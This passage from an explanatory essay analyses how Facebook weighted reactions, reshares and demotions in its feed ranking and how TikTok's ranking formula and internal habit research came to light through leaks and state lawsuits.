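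The formula also rewarded posts for reactions that people sometimes meant as disapproval. When a user asked for a "dislike" button, Zuckerberg replied publicly that people could use the angry face. A researcher noted in December 2019 that anyone who took this advice was in effect asking for more of the same, because the formula still counted an angry face as four likes. Another note from that month said that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. By July 2020 Facebook's researchers had found that the more "haha" reactions a civic post received, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. "Haha" was also the most common reaction to civic posts.

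### Predicted engagement and quality

In another 2019 analysis, Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, examined the ranking objective as a whole by comparing posts' predicted engagement with their grades on the Feed Unified Scoring System, an internal measure of quality. Posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality, according to a 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Allen co-wrote.

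A correlation like this can mislead if analysts look only at posts the feed has shown. Suppose half the posts in a pool are engaging and half are dull, and half of each group is good and half poor. A feed that ranks posts on both engagement and quality will drop those that are both dull and poor, and show the rest. Among the posts it shows, every dull one is good, but only half of the engaging ones are. Engagement now seems to go with poor quality, although the two were unrelated in the pool.

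Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms, but the platform staff at their workshop thought the evidence was often sufficient to show a real negative relationship. Several had found it was stronger for political and health content. Similarly, when Facebook asked users in a 2020 survey whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, "bad" answers were more common than average for posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%.

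Some people had used this relationship to build large audiences. In another 2019 report, Allen found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages for American Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement, so they didn't need to know the formula's weights. Their pages reached 140 million Americans a month, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021), and Sydney Business Insights adds that 75% of those users had never followed any of the pages. Allen wrote that Facebook had "not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates" to withstand these operators.

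### From five points to zero

The table shows how many likes an angry reaction was worth over time. The value of "love" rose at the end, and accounts differ slightly on the final values of some other reactions.

| Date | Angry | Other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| About October 1, 2020 | 0 | 2 for "love", 1 to 2 for the rest |

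The headline on Merrill and Oremus's article contrasted five points for anger with one for a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that this made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger. The criticism is fair, because until the fall of 2020 a heart was worth the same as an angry face. Some employees wanted to end this equal treatment.

In April 2019 Facebook set up a mechanism to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, although it is unclear where the company used it or what effect it had. In July employees began to circulate a proposal to count several of the reactions as one like each, or as nothing. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer. An employee called this an easy fix that raised "fewer policy concerns" than the technically difficult task of detecting toxic comments. At the last minute,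 Facebook dropped the plan to apply such measures worldwide. Early in 2020 it cut all the reactions to 1.5 likes each. A staff member explained that "the voice of caution won out" in the decision to keep them equal.

Further research helped change the weight of the angry reaction. Facebook found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. The points were supposed to reflect feedback that people found meaningful to receive, so the metric was failing at its own purpose. A proposal dated July 31, 2020 set the weight at zero. Facebook staff had first asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so public relations also played some part in the choice. An internal post on September 15 announced the change for around October 1, and Stars and Stripes confirms that the weight was zero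 by that date.

Users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active, according to Facebook's data scientists. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off after all. That seems right for the angry reaction, but Facebook was also changing other weights and filtering out deleted and single-character comments. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes, unless the data scientists tested the angry weight separately.

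The angry button also contributed very little to the total. A 2020 document lists 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At 1.5 points each, angry reactions made up less than 1% of the points from those three buttons. So it is not very surprising that activity held up, and the result is weak evidence about what would have happened if Facebook had cut a heavily used signal such as comments.

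The earlier example of the lake photo and the stranger's public post shows how much comments mattered. Suppose every emoji reaction to the public post is an angry one, and Facebook cuts the weight of angry reactions from five to zero without changing the other launch weights. The post's score falls from 1.31 to 1.155, still just above the photo's 1.15, because almost all of the post's score comes from comments. Confederation, a far-right Polish party with a large following on Facebook, told reporters in 2021 that it hadn't noticed much effect from the change.

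Facebook was slow to correct other weights too. To encourage people to broadcast live video, it let the weight on those videos go as high as 600. According to an internal document, this helped cause the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

### The refusal to extend the downstream change

Facebook found it harder to give up downstream MSI, the credit a post received for interactions further down a chain of reshares. Researchers had written in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on the downstream model. In early tests, reducing its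 influence on civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals, including one to extend the change beyond civic and health posts and beyond a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," Stepanov wrote in an April 2020 memo about the meeting. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but Stepanov added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

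This condition was much harder to meet than it sounds because the downstream model promoted posts for the same interactions that MSI counts. Removing the model would tend to lower MSI even if every lost interaction was an insult or a rumor. Facebook was using the metric its researchers had criticized to decide whether to accept a correction to it. Zuckerberg could reasonably have wanted a safeguard against breaking a product that billions of people used, but a measure of quality or user satisfaction would have been a fairer test of this proposal.

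Restricting the change to civic and health posts also limited its effect in some of the countries where Facebook most feared violence, because software had to recognize a post as being about politics or health before the change could apply. In the leaked post on the "Big Levers" experiment, Facebook employees wrote that the civic classifier did not have high coverage in many "At-Risk Countries". A political rumor that the classifier missed would keep its downstream boost.

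The researchers planned a test that would get around the problem by removing the boost from *all* posts. It would run for a month and include 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, but not in the United States. 1% would be a control group, and the other 3% would be divided among three changes. One group would lose downstream MSI, and the others would get limits on how fast or how far reshares could travel. The post describing the plan came after the civic and health launch, so the company had not closed off research on a broader change. However, the post described all three changes as suited to crises, not as the normal way to rank a feed.

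### Comments and shares in political ranking

Facebook went further on politics after the Capitol riot. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced on February 10 that the company would test showing people less political content, starting with a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia. By their estimate, such content made up only about 3% of what Americans saw on Facebook, but users had complained about it.

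On August 31, 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback on it. It extended the tests to more countries in October and again in May 2022, and applied the changes worldwide on July 19, 2022.

Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 description in which Facebook would "take away all weight by which we uprank a post" for its predicted comments or shares. Publicly, Facebook announced only "less" weight on comments and shares, which could mean a small cut. Facebook also had a promising substitute. In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predictions of whether users would call a political post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

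Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw News Feed ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive categories such as politics. His explanation came close to conceding what the researchers had argued since 2018. But the new policy did not reverse Zuckerberg's decision of April 2020, which concerned posts outside politics and health. A celebrity rumor or an insult to Juan's home town could still rank higher because it was likely to provoke comments.

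### Did Facebook refuse to act?

When the files became public, Facebook replied that it had tested MSI before launch and continued to revise it, and that political division had other causes. Spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for many decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, argued that Facebook was not the chief cause of polarization because polarization was not rising everywhere Facebook was popular.

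These answers are reasonable, but the researchers had mostly made a different argument, that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for hostility. That can be true even if division has much older causes. Experiments are needed to test whether the feed itself made users more divided. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to suggest that Facebook deliberately pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it. Nothing in the research on reactions shows that anybody set out to promote anger. The more serious criticism is that Facebook kept promoting it after its own staff had found the problem.

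Facebook made some changes and refused others. Between 2018 and 2022 it cut the weight of the angry reaction three times, removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts, and reduced or removed the credit that political posts got for predicted comments and shares. In April 2020 it decided not to extend the downstream change, citing lost engagement. It had also decided in 2019 to keep all emoji reactions equal, but staff explained that decision by their reluctance to judge some emotions as better than others. In an internal discussion of extreme parties, one employee was similarly uncomfortable treating some parties as less worthy of distribution, since all of them were legal. A colleague replied that Facebook should at least question "what kinds of messages are being amplified".

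The claim that Facebook acted slowly is easier to support. It set the weight for angry reactions to zero nearly three years after the first employee's question, though less than a year after the November 2019 study.

In late 2021 Facebook's leaders went further than this gradual approach. Tired of accusations of bias and censorship, Zuckerberg and the board chose the most drastic of several options and ordered the company to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to The Wall Street Journal. Views of high-quality news publishers then fell more than views of less trusted outlets, and complaints about misinformation rose. The Washington Times (2023) reported that an internal analysis found heavy demotions came at a "high and inefficient cost". By the summer of 2022 Meta had returned to the milder policy on comments and shares.

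Meta has since loosened its approach. In January 2025 it told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. It also reversed Facebook's default for political content. In September 2024 users had to change a setting to see more of it, but by May 2025 they had to change the setting to see less.

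## Penalties added after scoring, and why they often failed

Besides changing some of the weights, Facebook used a second layer of software to correct the order that its formula produced. This layer applies demotions. A classifier, meaning a model trained to recognize one kind of problem, estimates the chance that a post is, say, hate speech or a hoax. The ranking software then reduces the score that the main formula gave the post:

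final score = S × (1 − d)

Here S is the original score and d is the size of the cut. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of press reports on the leaked files, puts the cuts at 50% to 90%.

Demotions had to work against the main ranking formula. In a 2018 passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A formula that rewards predicted engagement raises such posts, so the demotion has to lower them by at least as much. Facebook's head of integrity policy, Jason Hirsch, said that "for adversarial reasons" the company would not reveal how it demotes different types of posts, according to Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion*.

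### Why Facebook demoted posts instead of deleting them

Facebook's classifiers missed nearly all hate speech at the level of certainty the company required for automatic action. An employee gave the figures in a 2020 email thread, which appears in *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft report by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack. Facebook required 95% precision, meaning that 95 of every 100 posts the software flagged had to be hate speech. At that setting, the software found about 1% of all hate speech. To find even 10%, Facebook would have had to accept precision below 25%.

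Suppose there are 10,000 hateful posts. At the strict setting, the software flags about 105 posts, of which 100 are hateful. At the looser setting, it flags 1,000 hateful posts but also more than 3,000 harmless ones. Deleting those harmless posts would be hard to defend, but showing them somewhat lower in the feed does less damage. The employee estimated that demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as Facebook's "hard actions" did.

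One version of this penalty cut a post's score by a percentage equal to the classifier's estimated chance that it was hate speech. An employee called this "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence". But the penalty was mild for posts the classifier was unsure about. For example, a post with 1,000 points and a 10% estimate kept 900 of them.

### How a post survived a 90% cut

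The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. A few posts reached a billion, according to Merrill and Oremus. The table compares posts the software demoted with an ordinary post that scores 400.

| Original score | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | Still above 400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 60 | No |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | Only after the 50% cut |
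| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Yes |

A post with score S that is demoted by a fraction d outranks an ordinary post with score T whenever S is greater than T / (1 − d). A 50% cut fails if the demoted post starts with more than twice the other post's score, and a 90% cut fails if it starts with more than ten times that score. The formula gave high scores to posts predicted to draw a great many comments and reshares, so the penalty was weakest on the posts likely to spread furthest.

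One employee, worried about extreme cases, wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." The published accounts don't include a count of the posts that stayed at the top despite a demotion. Halving a score pushed most copies of a post far down users' feeds, according to Nieman Lab. An outside study, *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, found that engagement per post fell significantly after a group or website had published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. Both findings are compatible with the employee's worry, because an average can fall while a few very popular posts stay at the top.

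Facebook's promotion of live video made high scores more likely. Facebook's *Taking into Account Live Video When Ranking Feed* (2016) described live video as a new type of content whose ranking signals the company was still learning. Digital Trends reported that, from March 2016, Facebook ranked videos higher while they were live than after the broadcast ended. If the peak weight of 600 multiplied the whole score, a video that would otherwise earn 20 points could reach 12,000, and a 90% cut would still leave it with 1,200.

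The same video would score 1,200 before the cut and 120 after it under the cap of 60 that Facebook imposed after the Capitol attack, well below the ordinary post. Merrill and Oremus list the cap among safety efforts that Facebook had "previously undone", so Facebook may have had a similar limit for a time before the attack. Facebook did not answer their questions about live video.

### Other ways to limit a harmful post

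A larger cut is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work for every score. A post with 10,000 points needs a cut of more than 96% to fall below 400, and one with a billion points needs a cut of more than 99.99996%. A cut that large amounts to deletion, so posts the classifier flagged by mistake would disappear from the feed too.

A fixed cap on scores solves this problem. If no post can enter the demotion stage with more than 1,000 points, a 90% cut leaves at most 100. But a wedding announcement and a viral rumor may both reach the cap, and the software then needs another way to order them. The cap on live video limited one source of high scores, but the published accounts do not mention a general cap.

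Facebook could also stop recommending certain groups and pages to people who had not joined or followed them. It had good reason to do this with political groups. In one recommendation feature in the United States, groups that Facebook later took down received 14.6% of the views of political groups, compared with 0.8% of the views of other groups. But this remedy also depended on classification. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) found 12 political groups among the 100 that Facebook recommended most often to a panel of users. Facebook's filter checked only the last seven days of posts, so a group that had not posted about politics for a week could pass. A separate rule against recommending groups less than 21 days old did not require Facebook to classify their content. Neither rule removed posts from the feeds of people who had already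 joined.

Changing the main formula affects even posts that no classifier has found. In the leaked post on the "Big Levers" experiment, Facebook employees argued that limiting reshares and removing downstream MSI were "more defensible" than penalizing particular posts, because they changed how everything spread. Facebook had already demoted posts further down a reshare chain in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee reported that this reduced inflammatory content. Such changes also reduce the reach of harmless posts.

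A separate penalty layer can also break while the feed seems to work normally. In 2022 Facebook confirmed a ranking failure in which, for six months, its systems did not suppress posts containing nudity, violence and Russian state propaganda, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook confirms 'massive ranking failure'*.

### The "bad for the world" experiment

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments Facebook ran in 2020, which employees called "P(Bad for the World)". Engineers built on the survey that had asked users whether posts were bad for the world by training a model to predict their answers. The software then demoted the posts that the model predicted users would call bad for the world.

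In early tests, users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," and this motivated the team to try something else. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

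The newspaper account doesn't give the size of either effect, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large improvement to avoid a trivial loss. Spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never made a News Feed change *solely* because of its effect on time spent. This may be true, but lost sessions are the only drawback of the stronger version mentioned in the summary. A milder penalty might have been justified on other grounds, since someone might call a report of a massacre bad for the world because of the massacre and still want to read it, but the summary as quoted gives no such reason.

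### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook was willing to use much stronger demotions temporarily. Before the US presidential election of November 2020, its civic integrity team prepared 63 "break glass" measures, named after the instruction on a fire alarm. The table gives the history of some of these measures, drawn from the committee staff's list.

| Measure | Started | Ended | After January 6, 2021 |
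|---|---|---|---|
| Cut scores in proportion to the chance of hate speech | October 20, at full strength from October 28 | December 3 | Restored, then ended January 25 |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted misinformation | November 5 | December 3 | Restored January 14, ended January 29 |
| Demote low-quality news and boost high-quality news | November 7 | December 10 | Restored January 13, ended February 16 |
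| Slow the spread of links to unknown websites | October 9 | December 10 | No restart listed |
| Stop recommending political groups | October 20 | Never | Still in force |

Zuckerberg limited the strength of the proportional cut in April 2020 out of concern for MSI, and later allowed it at full strength only as an emergency measure. In October he delayed the change to news ranking because he was concerned about altering which news sources people saw just before the vote. Once Facebook made that change, posts from CNN, The New York Times and NPR became more visible, and posts from partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Roose and colleagues reported that employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

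An outside study suggests that the measures changed what people saw. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) compared how often Facebook users shared links with how often they viewed them. For a given number of shares, links with intensely partisan audiences got fewer views, and this penalty doubled during the emergency period. The sample was 130,448 links from a dataset that Meta supplied, according to a summary by Giglietto (2026).

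Facebook's own figures are harder to interpret. According to an internal slide, demoting repeat offenders reduced views of misinformation by roughly 42%, particularly in political groups. But misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat, so much of the drop may have come from people seeing fewer group posts overall. Facebook also removed a ranking boost from groups it considered unfit to recommend, which reduced views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4%.

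By early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels, and the company reversed at least 34 of the 63 measures. It argued that the measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm its usual processes. When a senator asked Facebook to keep them for the January 5 runoff elections in Georgia, it decided that a state election did not qualify.

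The reversal means that Facebook's normal settings gave probable hate speech more reach, even though the company knew how to reduce it. A proportional cut already demotes fewer posts when people post less hate speech, so a calmer period doesn't fully explain this choice. Lost usage is a better explanation, at least for some measures. In February 2021 the company's growth team "urgently" asked to end the remaining restrictions on groups. An internal assessment found that limits on invitations had reduced the number of people joining groups by 3% to 5%. Facebook also had weak evidence that the limits helped, because the assessment found no significant improvement in its highest-priority outcomes and only anecdotal evidence that the limits had slowed dangerous groups.

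The committee's staff concluded that poor moderation and inconsistent policies had contributed more to the January 6 attack on the Capitol than recommendation algorithms had. They also wrote that nobody will ever know how political conversation would have gone if the measures had stayed in place, so we can't conclude that the normal settings caused the attack.

### Why Facebook held back

Facebook limited some demotions out of fairness to people who had done nothing wrong. It said in *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) that it designed demotions around the needs of all three groups in the title. One proposed classifier was designed to demote "hate bait", posts that keep within the rules but provoke a flood of hateful comments. Facebook used it only on groups. Rosen explained that on pages it could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that attackers could reduce a page's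 reach by filling it with abuse. Facebook employees had also raised concerns that demotions disproportionately affected posts about Palestine, according to the directory of leaked files by Cameron and colleagues.

Free expression was another reason. After Zuckerberg's speech on the subject at Georgetown University in October 2019, employees had to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality", according to Tom Cunningham, a former Facebook data scientist whom the committee interviewed. Zuckerberg wanted to rely on what users valued instead of the company's own ratings of publishers, which is a defensible position for a company with so much influence over public debate. Cunningham thought Facebook also wanted to avoid a backlash from conservative publishers and politicians.

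Other leaked files support that suspicion. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook note, says that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. According to *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, an August 2019 post says that Facebook dropped a plan to favor high-quality news because "some quarters" might see anti-conservative bias. Facebook had earlier denied withholding any News Feed change because of its effect on one party. The committee's staff considered political fear a bigger cause of Facebook's failures before January 6 than the pursuit of engagement, so it would be wrong to attribute every rejected demotion to the ranking objective.

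Meta has since removed many of its demotions. In January 2025 it ended penalties for misinformation in the United States, although its own analyses had found that the classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%, according to Platformer. Meta said it was demoting too many posts just because it predicted they might break its rules. In July 2025 it dropped fourteen more categories, including posts with suspicious virality and posts by repeat violators, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. Meta now personalizes the demotion of posts that come close to breaking the rules, making them less visible to people who prefer not to see them, according to its *Types of Content We Demote*.

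## TikTok's scoring formula and its measures of habit

Facebook's formula gave the most points to comments and adjusted those points for how well two people knew each other. TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, can't rely much on friendship, because most of the videos in its main feed, For You, come from strangers. Its formula counts likes and comments, but also the time a user is likely to spend watching.

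The formula became widely known in December 2021, when Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the ranking system to nontechnical colleagues. An employee disturbed by the app's tendency to push users toward "sad" content leaked it, and TikTok confirmed it was genuine. The newspaper did not publish a copy, and it redrew the diagrams, as Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* points out. The public therefore has only the passages Smith quoted.

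### What the formula counts

The equation, as Gizmodo copied it from Smith's article, has four parts. With brackets added for legibility, it is

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Smith's article did not define the terms, and readers have interpreted them differently. Gizmodo took them to be facts about the video, such as how many likes it already has and how long it is. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats them as predictions about one user:

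| Term | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| P(like), P(comment) | The predicted chance that this user will like the video, or comment on it |
| E(playtime) | The time this user is expected to spend watching it |
| P(play) | The predicted chance that this user will play it at all |
| V | The value, or weight, that TikTok gives to each of these |

The second reading is almost certainly right. P and E are the usual symbols for a probability and an expected amount, and TikTok's Chinese sister app, Douyin, has since described its own ranking in the same way. Douyin multiplies the predicted probability of each action by the action's "value weight", according to Pandaily's *Douyin’s Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025). Douyin opened a website about its algorithm in March 2025. Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* links this step to demands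 from regulators.

The formula was not entirely secret before the leak. Pixel Envy quotes the journalist Zeyi Yang, who found the same equation, word for word, in a Chinese guide that had been circulating since January 2021. The guide did not name its app, but it listed three competitors and left out Douyin, the most obvious one, which suggests that the app was Douyin itself.

TikTok's formula is therefore the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook and Instagram use. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the newspaper, called the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff", as quoted by FlowingData (2021). He attributed TikTok's success to huge amounts of data and to users who are happy to watch what the software picks.

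The engineers called the equation "highly simplified" and wrote that the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic. The most important omission is the values, without which nobody outside TikTok can tell whether a like is worth two seconds of viewing or two hundred. The equation also has no terms for sharing a video or following its creator, although TikTok had publicly listed both among its strong signals the year before, along with watching a video to the end (Tech Brew, 2020).

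The document also mentions some adjustments that are missing from the equation. TikTok might rank videos higher if the user has watched the creator before, and lower if the user has already seen videos in the same category that day, to prevent boredom. It also penalized videos that openly asked for likes.

The best outside evidence on the weights comes from an experiment The Wall Street Journal ran earlier in 2021. It used more than 100 automated accounts with invented interests and concluded that watch time, repeat viewing and pausing counted most. That is consistent with a high weight on play time, but the Journal could observe only how the feed responded to its accounts, not the formula itself.

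### Retention and time spent

TikTok's "ultimate goal", according to the document, was to add daily active users. Smith wrote that, to do this, the company had chosen to optimize for two closely related metrics, "retention" (whether a user comes back) and "time spent". In the document's flowchart, these two metrics are directly below daily active users, and below them are the factors thought to drive them, including likes, comments and the quality of videos.

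Play time is both a goal and a term in the published formula. Retention is also a goal but has no term in the formula, so TikTok presumably expected the four predictions to serve as proxies for it.

An onboarding presentation for TikTok staff also described the recommendation system's goals as increasing how long people spend on the app and how often they engage with it, according to the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025), which quotes TikTok's files by document number. TikTok applied the same goals to phone notifications, running tests to find the "best push time and best push count for every user" in order to maximize daily users and retention.

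TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said in an April 2023 talk that the company's "goal is not to optimize and maximize time spent". That is hard to reconcile with these documents. A listener would have taken Chew to mean that TikTok was not trying to increase time spent, but its engineers and trainers had told colleagues that it was. His statement could still be literally true if TikTok valued time spent only as a means of gaining daily users, or if the company had changed its goals since 2021.

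### A video that nobody likes

A formula that counts watch time can rank a video nobody likes above one that many people like. Suppose Juan, the imaginary user from the earlier examples, might see either of two videos, a 12-second joke or a one-minute clip of a stranger trying to open a locked safe that turns out to be empty. All the numbers, including the values, are invented.

| | Value | Joke: prediction | Joke: points | Safe: prediction | Safe: points |
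|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Comment | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Play time | 0.2 per second | 10 seconds | 2.0 | 45 seconds | 9.0 |
| Play | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 80% | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | | **6.3** | | **9.8** |

The video of the safe ranks first because people wait to see what is inside. If a second of viewing is worth 0.1 points instead of 0.2, both videos score 5.3. The joke ranks first only if a second is worth less than 0.1 points, meaning that a like is worth more than 100 seconds of viewing.

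The result also depends on how TikTok measures play time, which the published passages do not explain. In its early days, when most of its videos lasted 15 seconds, Douyin ranked videos mainly by completion rate, the share of people who watched to the end. If the formula used the expected *share* of the video watched, and a full viewing earned 10 points, the joke would earn 8.3 points for play time and the safe would earn 7.5. The joke would then win with a total score of 12.6 to the safe's 8.3.

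The safe video also doesn't necessarily make Juan spend longer on TikTok. In the 45 seconds he spends on it, he could have watched four jokes. Ranking it first raises his total for the day only if it keeps him in the app longer than the jokes would have, and if it annoys him, he may be less likely to come back tomorrow. Time spent and retention can therefore conflict, and TikTok can't determine which matters more from the predicted seconds for a single video.

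### How Kentucky exposed its own secrets

Most of what the public knows about TikTok's research on habit comes from lawsuits by American states. On October 8, 2024, the attorneys general of 13 states and the District of Columbia sued TikTok after an investigation of more than two years. They had agreed to keep TikTok's documents confidential, so they blacked out the passages in their complaints that quoted those documents.

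Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the redacted text in Kentucky's 119-page complaint by copying it and pasting it elsewhere, because it was still in the file under the black bars. Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024) published the first excerpts the next day. A state judge sealed the entire complaint that same day at the emergency request of the attorney general's office, which had made the redaction mistake. But a Kentucky news site still had the complaint online the following Monday, according to MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction*.

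Most of the exposed material, about 30 pages in all, was the state's summaries of TikTok's studies and messages, with short quotations, so it is weaker evidence than the documents themselves. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) called it the first publication of internal TikTok communications, but two other states had already released some. The Utah Attorney General had published an unredacted complaint, which Hawai‘i's lawyers date to January 2024, and Nebraska released excerpts that September, as Legal Newsline's *Internal documents reveal TikTok’s awareness of addictive nature and ineffective safety tools* (2024) reported.

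In February 2026, Kentucky judge Kathryn Gabhart allowed the case to continue, according to WKMS's *Kentucky TikTok lawsuit calling app harmful to teens can move forward* (2026). Gabhart rejected TikTok's argument that the First Amendment barred the suit but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### 260 videos

The best-known figure in the exposed pages is TikTok's threshold for the "habit moment", which a new user reaches by watching at least 260 videos in the first week of having an account, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Hawai‘i's complaint quotes TikTok as wanting new users to reach that point because they would then use the app a great deal and "start to form a habit of coming to TikTok regularly".

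Kentucky's lawyers turned this into a claim about addiction. They wrote that "all it takes to hook an average user is viewing 260 videos", and that videos can be as short as 8 seconds and play one after another. They concluded that "in under 35 minutes, an average user is likely to become addicted".

The arithmetic is correct, since 260 times 8 seconds is 34 minutes and 40 seconds, but the conclusion doesn't follow from TikTok's finding. Eight seconds is how short a video can be, not how long people usually watch. If Juan watched each video for 30 seconds, he would need 2 hours and 10 minutes. TikTok's threshold also covered a whole week, so at that rate he could reach it with less than 19 minutes a day. And a habit of opening an app regularly is not an addiction, which usually means that someone cannot stop even when the habit is doing harm.

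Watching 260 videos may not cause the habit. People who enjoy TikTok will watch more in their first week and are also more likely to stay, so the same pattern would appear even if the number of videos had no effect. An A/B test that led some new users to watch more could settle this, but no such test appears in the published excerpts.

The figure still reflects badly on TikTok, because the company was measuring how habits formed and wanted new users to form one within a week. In 2020 it set a goal of promoting its livestreams "as a daily habit" among users as young as 16. The state could have criticized both goals without mentioning addiction.

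### What employees found in the feed

Employees also tested what the ranking would show them. One followed several accounts with names such as "painhub" and "sadnotes" and took 20 minutes to "drop into" what the employee called a negative filter bubble, a feed dominated by one kind of video. The employee had been in high spirits but reported that the experience made them sadder. Another employee found many videos that mentioned suicide. According to a separate document, users enter a filter bubble after 30 minutes in one sitting.

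These tests were informal, and the first employee had deliberately followed sad accounts, but the results support the worry that led an employee to leak "Algo 101". The published formula has no term for whether a video makes its viewer feel worse. If someone watches sad videos to the end, their predicted play time for similar videos will rise, and the formula will favor more of them. Because TikTok's videos are short, its software can detect this pattern from many views an hour.

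In 2023 TikTok introduced a button to "refresh" the feed. Hawai‘i alleges that the reset lasts only 200 videos, after which the software also uses the viewer's old history again. That is fewer videos than it takes to reach the habit moment.

The clearest internal criticism of a TikTok ranking objective concerns livestreams. Viewers can buy virtual gifts for hosts, who exchange them for money, and TikTok keeps a share. Employees wrote that the livestream algorithm "prefers feeds with gifts" and so "incentivizes sexual content". According to another internal document, sexual performances in return for gifts met most of the business's measures of success and rose in the ranking because the algorithm "prioritizes engagement". The same research found more than 100,000 livestreams with hosts under 15 in one month.

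Here TikTok staff identified both the harm and the part of the objective that rewarded it. Allyn and colleagues quote one TikTok official as writing that the streams with the highest engagement "may not be the content we want on our platform". In 2022 TikTok raised the minimum age for livestream hosts from 16 to 18, but Hawai‘i argues that children could still get around the limit by lying about their age.

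### "Not attractive subjects"

An internal TikTok report on the For You feed noted "a high volume" of "not attractive subjects". According to Kentucky's complaint, TikTok then changed the algorithm to show fewer of them, taking "active steps to promote a narrow beauty norm".

Allyn and colleagues went further than the quoted words, writing that TikTok had reworked the algorithm to amplify users it considered beautiful. The complaint's sentence mentions only demotion, though the effect may be the same in a ranked feed, since pushing some videos down moves others up. Louisville Public Media was more careful, writing that the wording "seems to suggest" a deliberate adjustment. It also traced the phrase "a narrow beauty norm" to an internal document about a visual filter. If so, the state's lawyers used TikTok's criticism of a filter to describe the feed.

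The published excerpts don't explain how TikTok judged attractiveness, whether the change affected every country, how large it was or how long it lasted. They also don't make clear whether engineers added a term to the formula or demoted videos after scoring. If Kentucky's summary is accurate, TikTok overrode its predictions of what people would watch based on attractiveness. That makes it harder to defend a harmful recommendation as simply the result of what users chose.

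### "Compulsive usage is rampant"

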